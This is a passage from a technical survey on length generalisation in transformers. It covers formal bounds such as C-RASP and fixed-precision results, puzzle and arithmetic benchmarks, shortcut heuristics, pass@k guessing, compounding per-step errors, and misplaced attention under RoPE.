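The conjecture also concerns the rule for choosing the next token. Cheng's programs turn a whole input string into an output string of the same length, which the model has to write one symbol at a time. To write the 40th symbol, it may have to find the 40th bit of the input. Zhou and colleagues found that models had difficulty with this when copying strings. Their models could copy strings without repeated symbols, because they could find their place by looking up the last symbol they had written. This method fails when there are only two different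 symbols, and the models failed to copy such strings. A short program for the whole string therefore does not guarantee a short one for the next token.

Cheng's result is strong evidence that a short RASP-L program is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence about the full conjecture, which is hard to test. Zhou and colleagues concede that finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so they cannot determine in advance how varied the data must be. They also cannot predict how far beyond the training lengths a model will succeed.

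### Puzzles that need a series of moves

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The model receives the current position and the goal, writes the next position, and continues from there. In Block World, it rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, it ferries a group across a river without leaving an unsafe combination on either bank. In Checkers Jumping, it swaps two sets of pieces by sliding and jumping. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

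| Puzzle | Number of puzzles, sizes 1–7 | Average moves needed, sizes 8–10 | Best score, sizes 1–7 | Best score, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | 549 | 8.7 | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| River Crossing | 630 | 6.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 2,700 | 55 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 596 | 11.1% | 0% |

The scores for sizes 1–7 are for held-out puzzles. The only Checkers Jumping puzzles that any model solved started in the goal position, and the only Tower of Hanoi puzzle that any model solved had a single disc. Of the four tasks, only Block World tests length generalisation, because the models had not learned the others even at the training sizes.

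Mannem and colleagues attribute the differences to the structure of the puzzles. One factor is solution length. If a model gets each move wrong with probability ε, it completes L moves with probability (1 − ε)^L. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 91% for nine moves but only about 3 in 100,000 for the 1,023 moves that Tower of Hanoi requires with ten discs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the models already failed with two discs, which take three moves, and River Crossing solutions are shorter on average than those for Block World. A better explanation for River Crossing is that a model has to check more of the position. A move is legal only if everyone on both banks is safe, while a Block World move depends only on the top of a stack. For Tower of Hanoi, the small number of training puzzles may also have mattered.

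The type of transformer also mattered. The 81% in Block World came from a pretrained T5 model with 60 million parameters, which reads the position and the goal together. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, solved 21–25% of the held-out puzzles at the training sizes and none of the larger ones. It reads from left to right, so it processes the position before the goal. Mannem and colleagues blame this order for its failure, and writing the goal first would have been a simple way to check. T5's own score fell from 84% at sizes 8 and 9 to 75% at size 10. They take this gradual decline as a sign that T5 had learned a general rule, but size 10 is only 1.4 times the largest training size, and an approximate rule might also work at that size.

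### What it takes to identify a rule

The RASP-L conjecture is informal. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a precise version based on C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The paper proves that an idealised learner can generalise to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program.

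Experiments have largely agreed with the C-RASP account. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers generalised on the problems in one test collection that had a program in an extended C-RASP and failed on those that did not. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of. But the guarantee, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, concerns a series of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and eventually settle on one algorithm. It does not give the length at which this happens.

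For finite automata, an exact answer is known. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, is always in one of a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The slides for *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) contain an example with two states, in which the symbol a leaves the state unchanged and b switches it. The automaton accepts a string if it ends in the state where it began, which happens when the number of b's is even, so this is again the parity problem.

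Suppose a learner knows that the rule needs at most two states and sees the right answers for all seven strings of up to two symbols.

| String | Answer | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | The starting state accepts |
| b | reject | b leads to a second state, which rejects |
| a | accept | a stays in the starting state |
| ba | reject | a stays in the second state |
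| bb | accept | b leads back to the starting state |
| aa, ab | accept, reject | Nothing new |

Only one rule is left. Strings of up to one symbol would not have been enough, because the rule "there is no b" gives the same answers on them and first differs at bb. For an automaton with c states, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* shows that seeing every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols is enough, provided the learner picks the simplest automaton that fits.

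Strings of up to two symbols are enough only if the learner is restricted to two-state automata. The rule "the number of b's is not exactly one" also fits all seven strings, but it needs three states and differs from parity on bbb. If three states are possible, the learner needs strings of up to four symbols to be certain. A transformer is not restricted to two-state automata, so it may not learn parity even from much longer strings, as the failures above show.

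### Bounds for transformers

Fixed precision, which allows each number in a transformer only finitely many values, also limits the rules that a transformer of a given size can compute. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that if two such transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on every string of any length. So if some transformer of this type computes the right answers at all lengths, a trained model of the same type that matches it on every string of up to C symbols is also right at all lengths.

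The theorem assumes that the transformers round the result of every operation, including those inside attention. They have no position encodings and look only at earlier positions, and the proof leaves out layer normalisation, a standard component of real models. "Agree" means that the numerical outputs are identical at every position. The length C is the smaller of

C₀ = r(LₛDₛF^(dₛ+1) + LₜDₜF^(dₜ+1)) + 1

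and

C₁ = (rLₛ + A)! / ((rLₛ)! A!).

s is the trained model and t is the correct one. L is the number of layers, D the width of the model and d the width of each attention head. F is the number of values a number can take, A is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and r is a constant that depends on the number format.

The proof builds an automaton that tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed. A transformer keeps everything it has read in memory, so the automaton can never return to a state it has left and can change state at most C times. If some long string leads to a disagreement, deleting all the symbols that leave the state unchanged gives a string of at most C symbols that leads to the same disagreement.

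The parity automaton, by contrast, keeps returning to its earlier state, so no transformer of this type can compute parity at every length in a single pass. Because there is no correct transformer to match, the theorem gives no guarantee for parity, however long the training strings are.

The bound is very large. With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, F^(d+1) alone is about 10³¹³. C₁ does not depend on head width and can be far smaller when there are few symbols; with two symbols, it grows with the square of rL. But Henry and colleagues also show that any bound derived in this way must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to F, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers and about 4 billion for 32-bit ones. They acknowledge that their results describe how the length grows but do not yet give realistic figures for particular models.

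Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a simple example of why long strings can be necessary. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects every string, on all inputs shorter than 65,536 symbols. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for fixed precision, the required length grows exponentially with model size in the worst case.

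The main result concerns transformers whose attention precision, measured in bits, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Even for two-layer models of this kind, no computable bound exists, meaning that no procedure can take the size of any such model and return a length that is certain to be enough.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* shows that a computable bound exists exactly when there is a method for deciding whether two programs agree on all strings. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that C-RASP has no such method by turning equations into programs. For x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, the program accepts a string only if the counts of four different letters solve the equation in positive whole numbers. The smallest solution is 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481, so the program rejects every string of fewer than about 1.15 million symbols, just like a program that always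 rejects. A general method for telling such programs apart would also determine whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that impossible.

Computable bounds exist for narrower classes. For one-layer C-RASP programs, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives a bound that grows with the square of T, which measures the size of the constants in the program. For a restricted kind of two-layer program, the bound is T raised to a power that grows with the number of attention heads. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this restriction excludes programs that check whether brackets are balanced and nested no more than four deep.

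Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, allow small errors and position information. They study limit transformers, which are idealised transformers with unlimited context. If the outputs of two one-layer limit transformers differ by at most ε on all strings of up to N symbols, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on all strings. N is of the order of the larger of

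2^(p/γ) and W²Δ⁷A⁶τ²/ε².

In this formula, p is the number of bits, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, and W measures the size of the weights. Position information repeats every Δ places, nearby tokens get special treatment up to τ places back, and A is again the number of symbols.

Short strings can be enough because attention takes averages. For any long string, there is a shorter one with nearly the same proportions of each symbol in the positions the model attends to, and the output will be nearly the same. The bound on sufficient length is still large. In one experiment, models had to average every fifth bit of a string. With Δ = 5 and A = 2, Δ⁷A⁶ is 5 million, and an ε of 0.1 raises this to 500 million before the other factors are included. In the experiments, the error levelled off as the test strings grew, and it levelled off lower after training on longer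 strings. This agrees with the direction of the bound but doesn't test its size. For two layers, Izzo and colleagues prove a bound that can grow exponentially with the weights of the first layer.

### Comparing the bounds with real tests

Experiments use much shorter inputs than these theorems require. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite as examples of successful length generalisation models trained on inputs of 50 symbols and tested on 150, or trained on 40 and tested on 500. Even 500 is less than a hundredth of the 65,536 symbols in the 16-bit example.

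The theorems for exact agreement also require every string up to the stated length. There are about 2 trillion binary strings of up to 40 symbols, so nobody can train or test a model on all of them. Cheng's 10,000 training examples per task amount to about five in a million of the binary strings with 21 to 30 bits.

Henry and colleagues also give a version for random samples. Suppose a trained model differs from the correct one on at most a share ε of all strings of up to K symbols, where K is somewhat larger than C times the number of symbols in the alphabet. Then it differs on a share of less than 3ε of all strings up to any greater maximum length. They also calculate how many random training examples a learner needs to meet the ε bound, if it fits all of them perfectly.

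In that calculation, longer examples can help far more than additional ones. One task is to say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. The answer is always no for strings of fewer than 15 letters, so no number of them is enough to learn the rule. About three in a million random strings of exactly 15 letters contain the whole alphabet, compared with about 78% at 60 letters. In experiments with ordinary training, models tested at five times the training length needed far fewer training examples when those examples were longer.

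Ordinary test sets don't meet the theorem's conditions for random samples either. Their inputs are much shorter than C. The theorem also assumes strings drawn uniformly at random from all possible strings, whereas a puzzle generator produces only valid puzzles and often favours some kinds. Izzo and colleagues note that any guarantee about average error requires some similarity between short and long inputs. For example, if some symbols appear only in strings above a certain length, training on shorter strings is not enough.

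Even if a test met all the conditions, the guarantee would allow a small share of errors, which could include every input with a long carry. Random sampling would also almost never produce a string of 65,536 a's, although it is easy to write down as "a, repeated 65,536 times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* measures strings in this compressed form and obtains a bound that grows only polynomially. This is a reason to add some very long, regular inputs to the random ones in a test.

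## How a model can score on longer problems without the algorithm

The theorems above concern correct procedures, but an incorrect procedure can also carry over to longer inputs. A model may score well on longer problems because there are few possible answers, because a problem's size reveals its answer, or because an approximation works well on random problems. It may also recognise familiar pieces of a larger problem, or get enough attempts to reach the right answer by luck. A length-disjoint split does little to rule out most of these explanations.

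### Few answers, and answers that follow from size

On a task with two equally common answers, such as parity, guessing scores 50% at every length. A score of 55% on longer problems is therefore little evidence that a model can compute parity, though it would be impressive for ten-digit sums, which are almost impossible to guess.

Guessing works better when some answers are more common than others. One example is the longest increasing subsequence problem, which Alam and Rastogi used in their reinforcement-learning study. An increasing subsequence is a selection of numbers from a list, kept in their original order but not necessarily adjacent, in which each number is larger than the one before. In the list 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, the longest is 1, 2, 4, which has length 3.

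If a list contains the numbers from 1 to n in random order, every order is equally likely, and one can count how many orders have a longest increasing subsequence of each length. *A047874*, Rains's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists these counts.

| Numbers in the list | Possible orders | Commonest length | Orders with that length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 3 | 61 | 50.8% |
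| 6 | 720 | 3 | 381 | 52.9% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 3 | 2,332 | 46.3% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 4 | 17,557 | 43.5% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 4 | 167,449 | 46.1% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4 | 1,604,098 | 44.2% |

Suppose someone fits a length-only baseline, which ignores the numbers themselves, on lists of up to 8 numbers and tests it on lists of 10. It has no data for lists that long, so it gives its answer for lists of 8, which is 4. This is right 44% of the time, slightly more often than on lists of 8, and within one of the right answer 90% of the time. The baseline's score does not fall beyond the training range, although it has learned nothing about increasing subsequences. The length-disjoint split would exclude a rule that breaks down at the ninth number, but not this baseline.

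"Always say 4" eventually fails because the correct answer grows with the list. According to *Asymptotics of the Longest Increasing Subsequence in Random Permutations* (2025), the average answer approaches 2√n for very long lists. This formula is far off for short lists, giving 6.3 at n = 10 when the true average is 4.3, but a guesser could fit a better curve to the training sizes and extend it. *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) cites a proof that answers typically vary around their average by only an amount of the order of n^(1/6). When a very long list becomes 64 times longer, the answer grows about eightfold but its variation only doubles. A guess based on size alone therefore becomes more accurate in percentage terms, but is exactly right less often. Under a scoring rule that accepts answers within 5%, this guesser would score better and better as the lists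 grew.

These counts apply to lists in random order, but many studies filter their problems. Alam and Rastogi keep a list only if exactly one selection has the maximum length, so that they can also score which items the model chose. *A167995* (Godbole, Goins and Wild, 2009), another entry in the same encyclopedia, gives the number of orders that pass this filter. There are 44 out of 120 for five numbers, 10,960 out of 40,320 for eight, and 834,166 out of 3,628,800 for ten.

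The filter changes how common each answer is. Of the 44 remaining orders of five numbers, 4 have answer 2, 27 have answer 3, 12 have answer 4 and 1 has answer 5. The filter therefore raises the accuracy of always answering 3 from 51% to 61%. For four numbers, even the most common answer changes, from 2 (13 of 24 orders) to 3 (6 of 10). Van Nimwegen (2023), in *A Combinatorial Proof for 132-Avoiding Permutations with a Unique Longest Increasing Subsequence*, describes counting the orders that pass as a difficult problem. There is therefore no simple formula for correcting the baseline, and a researcher has to compute it from the problems the generator produced.

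### Approximations that suit random problems

The five-column rule for addition does read its input, and it succeeds on long random sums because long carries are rare. Similar rules work for other tasks. Suppose a model has to say whether a chain of links joins two points in a network. In a large random network with an average of five links per point, about 99.3% of points belong to one giant cluster, and nearly all the others have no links. A model could answer "yes" whenever both points have at least one link. It would be wrong for only about 1 pair in 2,000, and that rate would not rise as the network grew. But the model would never have followed a chain, and in a network with two equal, separate clusters it would get about half the pairs wrong.

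Adding harder problems to the training data can make a model less likely to learn the algorithm and more likely to rely on a heuristic. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies transformers that learn whether two points in a network are connected, and divides what they learn into an algorithmic part and a heuristic part. In its analysis, the algorithmic part of a model with L layers can handle points up to 3^L links apart, which is nine links for two layers. Training on too many pairs further apart than this strengthens the heuristic. The paper proposes training mainly on networks within the model's capacity, which worked in experiments with simplified transformers.

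### Shortcuts in small transformers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how shallow transformers handle tasks that seem to need many sequential steps. Their models read 100 symbols and had to give the state of a finite automaton after each one. The 19 automata included parity, a walker on a line with a wall at each end, and rearrangements of five objects. The models had 1 to 16 layers and trained on at most a million fresh random sequences, far too few to memorise the task, since there are about 10³⁰ binary strings of length 100.

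For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same length. Training was unstable, so the result shows that transformers can find such solutions but not that they usually do.

A 16-layer model cannot update the state 100 times in a row within one pass. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for a solution that needs far fewer layers than there are symbols, and they prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. One kind of shortcut combines the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so seven rounds cover 128 symbols. For parity, a single layer can count all the ones and then look up whether the count is even.

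A shortcut in this sense can be exact, rather than heuristic, at the length it was built for. But pairwise combination needs another round each time the length doubles, so a trained network's fixed number of layers limits the lengths it can handle. The look-up method for parity is limited instead to the counts for which the network has learned the right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested this limit by changing the proportion of ones while keeping the strings the same length. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from the 50% used in training. The errors depended on the number of ones, as expected if the models had learned to look up counts. This supports Anil and colleagues' suspicion about their own parity models.

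Accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, partly because the models had not been trained on later positions. Randomly shifting the positions during training helped but did not restore perfect scores. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that update a state symbol by symbol, kept perfect accuracy, as did transformers that wrote out each state and attended more to recent symbols.

An easier length test could have missed the problem. A random string of 100 bits has more than 65 ones only about once in 1,000 cases. A model that answers correctly for counts of ones up to 65 and guesses above that would score about 99% on strings of 110 bits but only about 53% on strings of 150.

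Liu and colleagues did not claim to know which procedures most of their models had learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in models that track the order of objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from another input and observed how the answer changed. They also trained small classifiers to predict the current order, or facts about it, from the activity in each layer.

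Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the theory of Liu and colleagues. Others first worked out whether the whole series amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which with five objects halves the possible orders from 120 to 60. They then used a version of pairwise combination to choose among the remaining orders, though they seemed to have trouble doing this reliably. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model worked through the rearrangements one at a time. Which mechanism a model learned depended largely on chance, though an intermediate training task could steer it, and the mechanism sometimes made a large difference to performance on long sequences. These results make it harder to classify a model as using either an algorithm or a heuristic, since one model can use an easy feature to narrow down the answers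 and a more systematic procedure to finish.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) adds theoretical support for written steps, proving that a one-layer transformer trained on them learns to solve parity. As in Zhou and colleagues' format, each step depends only on the running result and the next symbol, so there is no large count to look up.

### Familiar parts of larger problems

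A large problem often contains smaller ones that a model has already seen. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching these parts to calculations in their training data. They tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles about which attributes belong to which house, and a selection task. In the last of these, the model has to choose numbers with the highest total from a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5, without choosing two that are next to each other in the list.

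"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 selection problems with up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. The model was nearly perfect on new problems within the training range, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Fine-tuning on written-out steps gave the same pattern. Two much longer training runs on multiplication, which together cost about $90,000, did not help either.

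Even when the whole answer was wrong, parts of it were often right. To predict which parts a model could guess, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about one part of the answer, such as a digit, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once some of the input, X, is known. A value of 1 means that X settles that part completely.

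The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3, so a table of 100 entries gives the last digit of every product, however long. The first digits of the two numbers also give a good estimate of the first digit of the product. The models had learned both patterns, along with the approximate size of the product and its number of trailing zeros. A study that gave credit for each correct digit would therefore reward a model for digits it can get without long multiplication.

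To test the matching hypothesis, Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into parts and counted how often the same parts occurred in training. Parts of problems the model solved correctly had occurred more often than parts of problems it got wrong. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a model that had learned a general procedure and was more reliable on the steps it had seen most often in training.

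The written steps are better evidence. When the model gave the right product of a four-digit and a two-digit number, its steps contained at least one mistake in 82.3% of cases. In those cases, the answer cannot have come from a correct written calculation. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. They say the fine-tuning data had no problems of this size, but the sizes they list for training without written steps include it.

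Later work explains some of these findings. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers idealised transformers in which each attention head looks at a single position. Such a transformer needs a number of written steps at least proportional to N to find individual digits of the product of two N-digit numbers. If it answers without writing any steps, it therefore cannot be using a procedure that works for every length, however well it scores on the lengths tested. No one has proved whether the answer digits a model has already written could serve as these steps, but the paper gives numerical evidence for a conjecture that would rule this out.

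*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to multiply numbers of 40 or 50 digits by a single digit. The models learned the product's digits from both ends at once, as would be expected if models first learn the digits that depend on the fewest inputs. The school method works from right to left because of the carries. The paper also trained models to compare two four-digit numbers. They improved on close pairs, such as 6183 and 6189, at the same time as on distant pairs, such as 7291 and 4813. A model that learned to compare the first digits before the later ones would have mastered the distant pairs first. However, the order in which a model learns does not establish which procedure it ends up using.

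The more general claim in *Faith and Fate* has held up less well. Dziri and colleagues argued that written steps could not solve the problem, because a transformer produces its answer one token at a time. Later, the formats that Zhou and colleagues devised for parity and addition, and the recursive model of Yang and colleagues, gave high scores well beyond the training range. The steps have to suit the model, and the ones used to fine-tune GPT-3 evidently did not. The scores in *Faith and Fate* for unassisted models, such as 59% for GPT-4 on products of two three-digit numbers, are for systems from early 2023.

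### Luck over many attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right, so a model can raise its score by spreading its guesses. If a model guesses at random among 8 equally likely answers, its chance of being right at least once is 12.5% with one guess, about 66% with 8, and about 98.6% with 32 (1 − (7/8)³²). Self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer, would still give this model about 12.5%, because that answer is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

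Knowing how size affects the answer makes guessing more effective. For random lists of 10 numbers, the longest increasing subsequence has between 3 and 6 items 98.4% of the time. A guesser that picks one of these four lengths at random is right only 24.6% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass@32 is about 98.4%. A baseline that always answers 4 scores 44% however many attempts it gets. Pass@32 therefore ranks the random guesser far above the baseline, although neither uses the numbers in the list.

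Scoring the chosen items instead of the final number makes a lucky success less likely, but not always by enough. There are 210 ways to choose four numbers from ten. If exactly one of them is right, 256 random guesses of four numbers include it about 70% of the time. There are 38,760 ways to choose six numbers from twenty, so 256 random guesses of six numbers succeed less than 1% of the time. As lists grow, the chance of guessing the items falls faster than the chance of guessing the length. Alam and Rastogi also point to a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is correct, but note that it is harder to apply on a large scale.

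When a program can check answers with little computation, making many guesses and checking each one can be a practical way to solve small problems. But the check has to cover the whole task. In activity scheduling, a program can easily confirm that the activities in a set do not overlap, but confirming that no larger set exists means solving the scheduling problem.

### When a heuristic is good enough

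If a heuristic is accurate at every tested size, it may be all that an application needs, and the user may have no reason to care how the model finds its answers. Dziri and colleagues suggest using transformers where an approximate answer will do, for example to find the leading digit of a product. Liu and colleagues call shortcuts "perfectly valid" ways to represent a step-by-step computation. Shortcuts are also faster, because a shallow network processes the symbols in parallel.

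This is reasonable when the problems in use come from the same source as the test problems and are similar in size, and when mistakes do little harm or someone will catch them. The five-column rule's rare mistakes on random sums may be acceptable in a rough forecast. Even the length-only baseline could be adequate for someone who needs the length of an increasing subsequence only to within one.

The argument fails when the inputs in practice differ from the random ones in the test, or when one result feeds into the next. An odometer that added 1 by the five-column rule would be right up to 999,999. The next kilometre needs a carry through six nines, which the rule would drop, so the odometer would return to zero and every later reading would be a million too low. The argument also doesn't cover problems larger than those tested, where a user has only the score on smaller problems to go by.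 An algorithm would be right at those sizes too, so it matters whether the model has learned one.

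## How a model can fail on longer problems despite a sound procedure

A model can follow a correct procedure and still fail on longer problems because it makes an occasional slip, reads the wrong part of a long input, stops writing too soon or runs out of tokens. A drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned no algorithm. These failures are as bad as a wrong rule for a user who needs the right answer, but a researcher studying what the model has learned needs to distinguish them from a wrong rule, which is not possible from the overall score alone.

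### Slips over many steps

The calculation used earlier for puzzle moves applies to any procedure with many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error makes the answer wrong, it solves 90% of problems with 10 steps, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100. The score falls even though the model follows the same procedure with the same accuracy at each step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same relation to work out how long a task a model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step and s the required success rate, the number of steps is

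H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step can solve problems of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and a model with 99.9% accuracy can solve problems of about 693 steps at the same rate. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on short problems, but it makes the length the model can handle about ten times greater.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. If errors cluster, the score falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. For example, a model that gets every step wrong on 1% of problems and every step right on the rest has 99% accuracy per step, but it solves 99% of problems at any length. A model that corrects its errors also does better than the formula predicts, while one that becomes less accurate as it goes along does worse.

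Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy on a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing any steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the share of runs in which the best model, Qwen3-32B, still had a correct record fell below half within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that share would have remained above half for 68 turns.

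Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the turns went on. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so a long context did some harm by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they put more errors into the record. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but errors in the record still made them worse. Slips in these models are therefore not independent, because one makes the next more likely.

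In thinking mode, however, the Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a further test, each model received many words at once and had to return the sum. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If slips were independent, this would mean about one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

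A researcher who has measured accuracy per step on short problems can use the formula to predict the score on longer ones. If the prediction holds, the errors can be explained without assuming a wrong rule. If accuracy falls faster than predicted, the rule could be breaking down or slips could be becoming more frequent. Repeated attempts might help distinguish these causes, because random slips should give a different wrong total each time, often leaving the right total as the most common answer even when most attempts fail. But in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only slightly increased the length of problem that models could manage, possibly because attempts at the same problem tend to go wrong in the same way.

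### Attention to the wrong place

A model can also apply the right operation to the wrong part of the input. AttentionSpan, the set of generated tasks described earlier, lets researchers look for this error directly. Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three small pretrained models on short problems and measured both the share of answers that were entirely right and the share of output tokens that were right.

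| Task | Model | Short problems solved | Long problems solved | Tokens right on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | Llama 3.2 | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| String reversal | Qwen2.5 | 99.0% | 21.8% | 76.3% |
| String reversal | Gemma 3 | 96.9% | 6.0% | 37.6% |
| Addition | Llama 3.2 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 64.8% |
| Addition | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 44.8% | 92.8% |
| Addition | Gemma 3 | 100% | 2.6% | 67.9% |
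| Multiplication | Llama 3.2 | 86.0% | 0% | 73.9% |
| Multiplication | Qwen2.5 | 56.3% | 0% | 80.1% |
| Multiplication | Gemma 3 | 89.6% | 0% | 77.2% |

On long reversals, Llama 3.2 got 96.2% of tokens right but only 53.8% of strings. If each token had an independent 96.2% chance of being right, and the lengths were spread evenly from 11 to 50 characters, about 34% of strings would be entirely right. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the strings.

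A model can get a high share of tokens right without a sound procedure. The multiplication answers include plus signs, an equals sign and often zeros, which a model can predict without multiplying. On long multiplications, all three models got about three-quarters or more of the tokens right but solved none of the problems.

Each AttentionSpan problem comes with a list of the earlier tokens that a correct procedure needs for each token of the answer. In string reversal, that is the one character to copy next. Spiegel and colleagues measured the share of the models' attention that went to the needed tokens, combining all heads and layers. For Llama 3.2 on reversals, this share was 4.55% when the output token was right and 2.36% when it was wrong. On translating symbols with a table, the difference was much smaller for two of the models. For Gemma 3, for example, the share was 5.04% when the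 token was right and 4.91% when it was wrong.

The researchers examined a single attention head that found the character to copy in short strings. In longer strings, the head still attended sharply to one character, but it was a distant, irrelevant one. They suspect the cause is the models' rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode the distance between two tokens by rotating the vectors that represent them. Longer strings contain distances that did not occur during fine-tuning.

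To test whether misplaced attention caused the errors, Spiegel and colleagues picked the heads that attended most to the needed tokens in short problems. On long problems, they raised those heads' attention to the needed tokens by a fixed amount. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points, so misplaced attention caused many of the errors.

The result is weaker evidence that the models had learned how to reverse a string. Reversing a string is mostly a matter of locating each needed character, and the intervention supplied that location, so the models only had to copy the character. The researchers also chose the number of heads that gave the largest improvement on the task, so 90 points is a best case. For the translation task, raising attention everywhere did not work, and they had to raise it only where a head already attended somewhat to the needed token.

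A longer input contains new positions as well as new distances between tokens. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the two by keeping the context at 256 tokens and changing only the distance. The models had to copy ten numbers after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training. All the models did well within that range, but at other delays, those with RoPE did worst and those with no position encoding did best. Models without an encoding can still get information about token order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

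Unfamiliar distances can thus cause failure even when every position is familiar, which fits the suspicion about RoPE. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but less than proportionally. Nevermann and Gros supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so compounding errors cannot explain their results. However, their eight-layer models performed only copying tasks, and other tasks may depend on distance differently.

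Context length can matter even when the procedure and the size of the puzzle stay the same. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by depth-first search, which tries a digit and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. Models that wrote the whole search as one chain of thought failed beyond a certain context length. Models of the same size that regularly replaced the chain with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, so the first group's failures do not show that a model of that size cannot learn the search. Larger models handled longer chains, while raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

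### Layout, carrying and recombination in addition

Several faults can contribute to one low score. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small one- and two-layer transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This set contains every case of adding two digits with or without an incoming carry, so a model that fails on three-digit sums was still trained on every digit rule.

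Shintani first changed only the layout. The model trained on sums such as 49+07=056 and was tested on the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.08%, although the numbers were no larger. Position encodings designed for arithmetic did not help. Adding sums in the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44.3% but lowered it on the original layout to 58.9%. In a test on longer numbers, this failure would have looked like an inability to add them.

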